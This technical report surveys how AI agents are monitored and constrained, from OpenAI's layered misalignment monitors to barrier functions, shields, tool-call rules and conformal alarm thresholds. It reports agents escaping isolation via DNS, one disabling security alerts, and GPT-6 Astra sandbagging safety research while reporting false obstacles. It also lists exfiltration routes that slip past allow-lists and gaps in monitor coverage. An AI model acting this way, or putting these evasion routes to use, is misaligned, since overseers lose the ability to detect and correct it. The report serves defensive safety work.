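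OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

An hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets. That is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but containment measures would have to prevent a quick leak.

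In August the requirement covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the stronger GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varied a good deal between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. The total overhead is therefore unknown. A linear probe would account for very little of the 20%, so most of it probably goes to the models that investigate what the probes flag.

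### The later layers and their limits

OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The table is based on descriptions of this system in Diario TI and in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What runs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
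| 2 | Investigative agents, one for security and one for alignment | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Transcripts compared with network logs and other records |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next layer. If that sample contains three genuine problems, a reasonable estimate is that the probes missed about 60. The sample is less useful for rare problems. If the probes miss ten separate episodes, the sample has only a 40% chance of including at least one, and they would have to miss 59 for that chance to reach 95%.

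OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its programming agent, straight to the reviewing model without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they raise too many false alarms on such work. In these workloads, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. So although the probes need little compute, they bring no saving in some of the settings where OpenAI considers the risk highest.

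False alarms also limit how people respond to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour, that alerts from other traffic are limited to working hours, and that paging is off for internal Codex use. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is still developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

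Two results suggest that the system can work. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran this replay after strengthening the monitors in response to the same incident. The second result is more convincing because it came from a live training run, in September. A model used DNS to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

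Neither result includes an error rate. The October account contains no detection rates, according to Diario TI, but OpenAI says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI attributes part of that lead to having written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

Any such rate would apply only to the traffic that the system covers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR estimated about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring before the expansion. If misconduct were spread evenly over the traffic, a monitor that detects 95% of the misconduct in the traffic it examines would have caught between 71% and 89% of all misconduct.

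The clearest known missed detection involved behaviour that the monitors covered. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety research tasks and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its misalignment monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment.

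In a programming test with otherwise matched tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. The cause is uncertain. Marcus Williams, also quoted in the post, thinks the model may simply regard the tasks as suspect and prefer not to refuse openly. Randomly sampling unflagged traffic does little to catch this kind of failure, because the later monitoring layers also have to recognise the behaviour.

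### Monitoring as part of a safety case

A safety case, long used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as an aspiration, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches a large share of misaligned actions, and for alerts that page a person and pause the run before it causes harm. They cover training but not internal or external deployment.

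*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The company combines monitoring with sandboxes and alignment training so that safety doesn't depend on any single safeguard. It is therefore important for a safety case to examine whether the safeguards fail independently, because an agent that breaks out of its sandbox might also gain access to the monitor's records.

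*How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause it. Fewer flags can mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models. It also reports that one agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. The September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. This preserves evidence for investigators, but alerts also need a channel that the agent cannot switch off.

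## Cost limits, barrier functions and rules on actions

Divergence, entropy, gradients and activations all describe the agent, so connecting any of them to harm requires a further argument. A constraint can instead limit something in the world or in the agent's actions, such as the number of confidential files that leave the company, the gap between a car and a wall, or the hosts a program contacts. A limit enforced at every step can block an event, but a limit on an average gives a much weaker guarantee because the event can still happen on some steps.

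### A limit on expected cost

The usual framework for average limits is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the constrained version, which adds a cost $C$ for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

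$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d$$

where $\gamma < 1$ discounts later steps. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the limit.

For the file-sending agent, the cost could be 1 for each confidential file sent outside and 0 for every other step. Discounting then gives later leaks much less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a leak at step 100 counts for 0.37 and a leak at step 1,000 for only 0.00004, so a limit of 0.01 would allow an agent that leaks one file at step 1,000 of every run.

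A common training method sets a price $\lambda$ on cost and subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward. After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises the price if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes. If the price starts at zero, the agent has no incentive to avoid costs until it has already exceeded the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the price is still adapting, and that nobody should confuse this method with a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

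### How far one update can exceed the limit

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every policy during training, including the ones before the last. They start from an exact identity for the change in cost between an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with the old policy's average there, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in each state. The algorithm cannot sample the new policy's states before the update, so it uses the old policy's states. It then chooses the update with the highest estimated reward, subject to an estimated cost of at most $d$ and an average KL divergence from the old policy of at most $\delta$.

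Using the old states introduces an error of at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation between the two policies' actions. Pinsker's inequality limits that total variation to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

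With a KL step of $\delta = 0.01$, a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the last term is $0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 / 0.0001$, or about 140. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a KL step of about $5\times10^{-7}$, which is 20,000 times smaller. The bound is more useful over short horizons. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same other values, the excess is at most 1.3, and the highest possible cost is 10.

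Two further problems limit how well the theorem applies to a real training run. $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited, so samples cannot establish it. The theorem also assumes an exact solution to the update problem, but the practical algorithm uses a linear approximation of the cost and estimates everything from samples.

Such updates can still help, because the bound describes the worst case, in which the new policy moves toward the states with the highest cost advantage. The estimated cost has the correct value and gradient at the current policy, so for small steps the error shrinks faster than the step size. The algorithm also measures the cost again with the next batch. If the policy has exceeded the limit and no permitted update would bring it back within the limit, the algorithm makes an update chosen only to lower the cost.

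Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by limiting a padded cost, which is the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In simulations, robots earned reward for running in a circle or collecting apples, and incurred a cost for leaving a safe area or touching bombs. The algorithm kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training. An adaptive penalty weight did worse, and in one task the cost jumped around iteration 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run. A fixed penalty weight was very hard to choose. In the same task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn reward. Most of the plotted results show the padded cost, but a separate comparison found that the true cost also stayed near its limit.

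### Limits on bad runs and on single actions

Several methods target rare, costly runs instead of the average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits a high quantile of the cost with a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. If a run's cost has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Pr(\text{cost} \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

If $\mu + 4.4\sigma$ stays under the limit, the probability of exceeding the limit is below 5%. This holds for any distribution of costs, but the algorithm has to estimate $\sigma$, which is difficult when costly runs are rare. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the largest violation in a run instead of the sum, so a long safe stretch cannot compensate for one dangerous state. Like the 2017 method, its training algorithm approximates an update that has a proved bound.

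In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add a check before each action. They train a second network, the critic, to overestimate the probability that an action leads to failure. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent draws another action, up to 100 times. If none passes, the agent still takes the one with the lowest estimate.

In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when the limit was zero, mostly early in training when the critic was inaccurate. The critic learns to recognize failure only from examples of it, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that training without any failures is impossible. Their bound on the probability of failure contains the same extra term as the 2017 bound. With a KL step of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, that term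 alone exceeds 1 unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0007.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function gives a guarantee for every step if the designers have a good model of the system. It assigns each state $s$ a number $h(s)$, which is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The constraint allows each step to use up at most a fraction $a$ of the remaining margin:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

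The proof that the system never leaves the safe set takes two lines:

1. If $h(s_t) \ge 0$, then $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)\,h(s_t) \ge 0$.
2. The system starts with $h(s_0) \ge 0$, so by induction $h(s_t) \ge 0$ at every step.

For example, suppose a car approaching a wall can brake at up to 2 m/s², and its controller sets the braking once a second. At $v$ metres per second, the car needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop, so if the wall is $x$ metres away, $h = x - v^2/4$ is a suitable barrier function. At 10 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, $h$ is 15. With $a = 0.2$, the value of $h$ one second later must be at least 12.

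| Action for the next second | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance afterwards (m) | $h$ afterwards | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 10 | 30 | 5 | no |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 9 | 30.5 | 10.25 | no |
| Brake at 1.4 m/s² | 8.6 | 30.7 | 12.2 | yes |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 8 | 31 | 15 | yes |

Keeping the same speed for one more second would still leave room to stop, but it would use up two thirds of the margin. A smaller $a$ makes the car slow down earlier and more gently. Full braking leaves $h$ unchanged, so the controller always has at least one allowed action. Without that property, the constraint could be impossible to satisfy.

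The proof assumes that the model is right. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 1.5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 25 metres from the wall, the model gives $h = 0$, which means that full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall. But the car needs 33 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 5 m/s. In general, if the real value of $h$ can fall below the predicted value by up to $e$, the constraint ensures only $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-a)h(s_t) - e$. Near the boundary, the right side is negative, so the first line of the proof fails.

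Designers can repair the proof by planning for the worst brakes they expect. With $h = x - v^2/3$, the margin at 10 m/s and 40 metres is 6.7 instead of 15, so the car has to slow down sooner. The constraint then blocks collisions with the wall on any road where the brakes can slow the car by at least 1.5 m/s², and someone has to test the brakes to establish that they can.

### Shields

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break the constraint, whereas the mechanism Schneider studied only halts the program. Halting the program that controls a car moving at 10 m/s does not make the car safe, so a shield needs a safe action to substitute.

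Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe such a filter as a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between the agent and the fallback. If $\ell(s)$ is the distance from failure in state $s$, the best that any policy can do from a starting state is

$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

If $V(s_0)$ is negative, the shield has started too late for any policy to avoid failure. For the car, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall, and $V$ equals $h$ because the best policy brakes fully and stops $h$ metres short of it. $V$ is easy to calculate for one car and one wall. For a robot that works from camera images, nobody can write down how an action changes the next image, so researchers try to learn $V$ from data.

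### A learned barrier for a robot arm

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built such a monitor for a robot arm whose policy imitates human demonstrations. They combine three scores into a local safety score $h(s,a)$. The three scores measure whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network weights them according to the stage of the task, since the gripper necessarily hides the object during a grasp.

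A second network, $Q$, predicts the lowest score that will occur during the rest of the run:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\big).$$

If $Q$ is non-negative, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the monitor adjusts the action in at most 10 steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$. Training $Q$ required examples of failure, and collecting them on a real robot would have damaged it. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task in the simulation. About 40% of these attempts failed.

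They then tested the monitor with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30 degrees.

| Task | Setting | Runs per condition | Success without the monitor | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a sweet | simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl | simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking up a sweet | real robot | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Moving an object to a bowl | real robot | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

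Some rates do not match the run counts, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5 runs, but the improvement is too large for this to matter much. Even after 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

On held-out data, the monitor classified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe and 1.58% of safe cases as unsafe. It gave warning an average of 0.41 seconds before a failure. It also did better than a monitor based on disagreement among five copies of the policy, which was barely better than guessing. The copies tended to agree on the same wrong action, a general weakness of uncertainty measures.

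Another comparison shows that a network can detect danger well but be poor at leading an agent out of it. Ahmed and Begum trained $Q$ to peak at demonstrated actions and fall off around them. It detected danger with a ranking score of 99.9% and led back to safety in every case. A barrier network trained only to classify states scored 98.7%, but its output was nearly flat in the unsafe region, so following its slope led back to safety only 6.9% of the time. Recovery was judged by a reference safety function rather than by the outcome of a run.

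None of this guarantees that the event is blocked. The two-line proof requires its inequality to hold in every state, but training fits $Q$ only to the states in the data. $Q$ also predicts what happens if the original policy continues, but the monitor may change later actions as well. Ahmed and Begum claim only empirical assurance within the range of disturbances they tested. Their simulation somewhat overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. A statistical test on new runs can turn results like these into a probability bound.

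### A learned guardrail for language models

Pandya and colleagues applied the same idea to language-model agents and presented the work in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with 1 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train it to predict failures several steps ahead and choose actions that avoid them. One guardrail can protect different agents because it needs only their proposed actions, not their weights.

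In the main test, the model received a text description of obstacles and steered a simulated car that moved at constant speed. Each model in the table chose every steering action itself.

| Model in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdict about each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
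| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's monitor was less impressive than its driving. It approved 99% of the actions that turned out safe but missed 44% of those that led to failure, a rate that would be hard to accept in a real car. Pandya and colleagues attribute the misses to overconfidence about the fallback policy's ability to recover.

In another test, a shopping agent had a full cart, a budget of \$50 and a limited number of chances to remove items before checkout. ReGuard met the budget for 7 of 8 carts, the same as GPT-4o, while smaller models managed 4 or 5. With so few carts, ReGuard's lead over the smaller models could easily be chance. A few lines of code that add up the prices and refuse any checkout above \$50 would give a stronger guarantee for this constraint. That code cannot decide which items to remove, so it would work well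 alongside ReGuard.

ReGuard also advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice cut the driver's failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment tested persuasion more than judgement. A shield that only advises cannot block an action, because the driver may ignore it. All these results depend on a simulator that reliably indicates whether harm occurred, which few software environments can do.

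### Rules on tool calls

Software agents have one advantage over robots, which is that a gateway can inspect each tool call exactly before anything happens. Developers often write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. If $\mathbf{G}$ means "from this step onwards, always" and $\neg$ means "not", the rule for the file-sending agent is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{read confidential} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{send outside}\big).$$

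Software can translate this automatically into the two-state automaton from the start of the report. The same rule can also be ordinary code:

```
if run.has_read_confidential and call.tool == "send" \
        and call.host not in company_hosts:
    refuse(call)
```

Rules written in code can include conditions that are awkward to express in temporal logic, such as a cap on total payments. But rules in temporal logic are easier to analyse, for example to check whether two of them contradict each other.

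*Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) summarises where three systems get their rules. People write the rules for AgentSpec and for Agent-C, the system behind the proof about complete runs in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. ProbGuard learns from harmless runs how likely each kind of step is to follow another. It outputs a probability estimate, so it needs a threshold and has an error rate, whereas a written rule gives a definite answer about each call.

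Many rules cover only a limited number of steps, to save memory or avoid false alarms. One such rule forbids an action within $k$ steps after a trigger. With $k = 5$, an agent that reads a confidential file and sends it six steps later complies with the rule. The version above would still forbid sending the file, because the automaton's state permanently records the read.

### What a network allow-list blocks

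An allow-list is simpler still because it needs no confidentiality labels or memory of the run. The gateway holds a list of hosts the agent may contact and refuses all other connections. If every connection passes through the gateway and the agent cannot edit the list, the agent cannot connect to an unlisted host. This guarantee requires no assumption about the policy, so it holds even if a planted instruction or a flaw in training leads the agent to try. The allow-list fully blocks connections to unlisted hosts, but it does not guarantee that no data leaks.

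| Route for the confidential file | Effect of the allow-list | What would close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to an attacker's host | Blocked | – |
| Email to an outside address through the company's mail server | Open, because the mail server is on the list | A check on recipients |
| Post on a public page of a listed site, such as a code repository | Open | A rule on which accounts and pages the agent may write to |
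| File contents hidden in the host names that the agent looks up | Open if lookups bypass the gateway | Answering lookups only for listed names |
| Message to a colleague, who forwards it | Open | Controls on the colleague's mail |

These gaps matter in practice, since the OpenAI incidents described earlier involved two of these routes, a post on GitHub and name lookups. A host name can hold about 250 characters, so an agent could send out a 50,000-character document in a few hundred lookups.

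Restricting the agent to reading from listed sites does not fully prevent leaks either, because the agent can still put a file's contents into the web address it requests. Adding the rule on confidential reads blocks more leaks but also blocks harmless lookups.

### Drift among permitted actions

Suppose the file-sending agent used to send one internal message a day and now sends 500. It has broken no rule about outside hosts, so the gateway logs no refusals. Fernandez (2026) argues in *From Admission to Invariants*, an April preprint, that a monitor that records only rule violations can't avoid this problem. Let $A_0$ be the set of runs that count as acceptable behaviour when the company authorises the agent, and let the signal $g$ be 1 if a run breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. By the paper's theorem, $g$ alone is not enough to determine whether a run belongs to $A_0$.

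The argument takes one acceptable run and one unacceptable run, neither of which breaks a rule. The signal is 0 for both, so no calculation from the signal can separate them. This reasoning is correct, but it assumes that some unacceptable run follows the rules. Fernandez tries to derive that assumption from the mere existence of acceptable and unacceptable runs, but it doesn't follow. If the company accepts exactly the runs that follow its rules, then $g$ identifies $A_0$ perfectly.

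The theorem also covers only rules that apply to each action separately. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement system he knows of works this way. However, the rule against sending after a confidential read depends on earlier actions in the run. A limit of 20 internal messages a day also depends on earlier actions, and it would make the drift in the example a violation. A company can therefore write rules against any drift it anticipates, and the theorem is best read as a warning about unanticipated drift.

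Fernandez proposes recording how often the agent uses each tool at the start and scoring how far later use diverges from that record. The score also includes the average risk of the tools and how far the agent delegates work to other agents. In simulations of 300 steps, drift began at step 50 and the score crossed its alarm threshold of 0.20 between steps 130 and 258. The rules never triggered because the simulated agent had no forbidden tools available. A further test used a standard agent framework, but with a simple random sampler in place of the language model.

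In one case the margin for detection was small, because the score was already 0.15 before the drift in tool use began and reached only 0.22 by the end. Fernandez gives no false alarm rate, and a harmless change in what users request would raise the score in the same way.

One comparison supports using a frozen reference, as with KL divergence. A detector that compared the agent with its recent history peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 as the history filled with the new behaviour. Using a frozen record avoided this decline.

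### Varied attacks and fixed patterns

Rules can also miss attacks whose form nobody foresaw. Zhang's study, accepted at an IEEE conference in 2026, examines monitors that look for fixed patterns, each a trigger followed by a forbidden action. If each rule matches exactly one pattern, $n$ rules can detect at most the attacks that follow the $n$ most common patterns. If attacks are spread evenly over 100 patterns, eight rules can detect at most 8% of them.

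Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attacks on GPT-4o mini in a simulated bank and office. The attacks hid instructions in the data the agent read. He then ran the same attacks against eight models and calculated the entropy of the attack patterns in bits.

| Model | Entropy of attack patterns | Claimed ceiling for eight rules | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
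| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Across eight models, several from the same families, the correlation between entropy and detection is −0.87. This is too little evidence to establish a general law, but it is a reason to test a monitor on each new model. Deriving new rules from attacks on Gemini did not improve detection on Gemini.

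The figures also have problems. Zhang took the patterns from attacks that the monitor had missed, although the theorem concerns all attacks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, he lists seven groups of similar attacks containing 54 of the 135 misses, and 81 attacks that fit no group. If each ungrouped attack counts as a separate pattern, the eight most common patterns account for 41% of the misses, not 27%, and the entropy is about 5.9 bits. The reported 2.81 bits is the entropy of seven equal groups with no ungrouped attacks.

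Entropy is also a poor substitute for the ceiling. If one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and 1,000 equally rare patterns share the rest, the entropy is about 5 bits, yet a single rule catches 60%. This contradicts a corollary in the paper that one rule could catch at most half of such attacks. Zhang's proposed test estimates entropy from 50 or more sample attacks. Developers who use it would do better to count how many of those attacks their rules detect.

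The assumption that each rule matches one pattern matters most for design. It holds for rules that describe the steps of a known attack, such as a balance check followed by a transfer, but not for rules that restrict an attack's effect. The allow-list, for example, stops every attack that ends in a connection to an unlisted host, whatever steps came before it, so variety among attacks does not lower its coverage. Variety does matter for harms that no single checkable action defines, such as a misleading summary or a transfer to a permitted but wrong account. For those harms, developers have to use patterns or detectors that make some errors.

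## Setting an alarm threshold with a statistical guarantee

An imperfect detector produces a score, and developers must decide how high that score must be to trigger an alarm. Statistical methods set this threshold with a proven error rate, which a threshold chosen because it looks sensible on past runs lacks. They work for any score, including a divergence, a probe's output or a language model's verdict.

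### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking the scores of past runs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) notes that its guarantee requires no assumptions about the detector or the agent. The guarantee requires only that the calibration runs and the new run be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs of the same agent on the same mix of tasks are exchangeable.

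To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless runs, the developers of the file-sending agent could take four steps.

1. Collect 999 harmless runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Give each run one score. If the detector scores every step, use the highest score in the run.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the 990th smallest.
4. Raise an alarm on any new run whose score exceeds the threshold.

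The proof is a counting argument. Put a new harmless run together with the 999 old ones. By exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. In general, with $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

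For a target of 1%, this requires at least 99 runs.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With a particular set of 999 runs, the false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, which keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold moves from the 990th smallest score to the 995th. At these settings, with fewer than 299 harmless runs, the rule sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

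### False alarms and misses

This calculation uses no harmful runs, so the guarantee does not limit how many the detector misses. A detector that outputs random numbers would also have a 1% false alarm rate after calibration, but it would catch only 1% of leaks.

Developers can control misses by calibrating on harmful runs instead. Suppose they have 199 runs that ended in a leak and set the threshold at the tenth smallest score. A new leak scores below the threshold with probability at most 10 in 200, or 5%. If this threshold is higher than the one from the harmless runs, any value between them meets both targets. If it is lower, the scores of harmless and harmful runs overlap too much for any single threshold to meet both. The developers could then ask a person to judge the runs that score between the two values.

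The limit on misses is usually harder to trust. The company has many ordinary harmless runs, but most of its harmful ones are staged, and a real leak may look quite different. An attacker who can test the detector will also look for leaks that score low, which breaks exchangeability.

### When the policy changes

Exchangeability also fails between the steps of a single run, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* describes a system that decides at each step whether a small model should hand the task to a larger one. The system adjusts its predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies on average. The paper does not claim a conformal guarantee for this adjustment, since it does not bound the chance of a wrong decision on new cases. Scoring each run as a whole avoids the dependence between steps, but it doesn't help if the agent changes.

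Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a normal distribution, so that the 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If further training raises the average score by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate increases to about 9%. Developers would probably notice that, but they might miss an update that lowers the scores of harmful runs, because the only visible change would be fewer alarms.

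Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address the case in which developers have data from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and want to deploy an optimised policy $\pi_t$. They know both policies' probabilities, so they can reweight the old data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w$ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the safe policy's. An action that the new policy takes three times as often counts three times.

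Estimating the risk of many candidate policies this way and deploying the most ambitious one that looks safe favours candidates whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore make the choice of policy part of the calibration.

1. Define a family of policies by capping the probability ratio, $\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min(\pi_t(a \mid x),\, \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x))$. A small $\beta$ gives almost the safe policy and a large $\beta$ gives the optimised one.
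2. Start from the smallest $\beta$ and increase it. At each value, compute the weighted average loss on the safe policy's data, adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
3. Keep the last $\beta$ before the average exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$.
4. In use, draw proposals from one of the two policies and reject some of them at random, so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy.

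This is the cap on the probability ratio that quantilizers use, except that data determine how high the cap can be. The expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

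Because of the imaginary case, lower tolerances require more data. If its weight is 10 and the other weights average 1, it adds about 1% to the estimate from 1,000 cases, so the method cannot certify a risk below about 1%. Certifying a risk of one in 10,000 would take about 100,000 cases, even if none of them contained a leak.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap let Prinster and colleagues set the infeasibility rate directly, and tolerances above 60% improved the best sequence found, because the model spent fewer trials on infeasible sequences. The experiment supports the claim that the method controls risk. But a tolerance of 60% is far too loose for leaks, and the experiment doesn't show how useful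 an agent remains under a strict limit.

They also extended conformal risk control, a method that limits an average loss by adjusting a parameter. The original proof requires that tightening the parameter never raises the loss. The share of false claims in a filtered medical answer doesn't meet this requirement, because a stricter filter can remove true claims and leave false ones. On answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the extended method kept that share at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

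The guarantee for policies is an average over contexts, so a policy with a 1% average risk could leak in every run that involves one rare type of document. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same. *WATCH* (2025) develops a running test for shifts in this mix in deployed systems, and Prinster and colleagues recommend this kind of test for deciding when to recalibrate.

Other recent work applies conformal methods to language-model agents in different ways. *G-CARB* (2026) proposes a risk budget for harm that arises from combinations of steps. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without any assumption about the distribution of cases. Methods of this type typically adjust a level of caution $\lambda$ after each loss:

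$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

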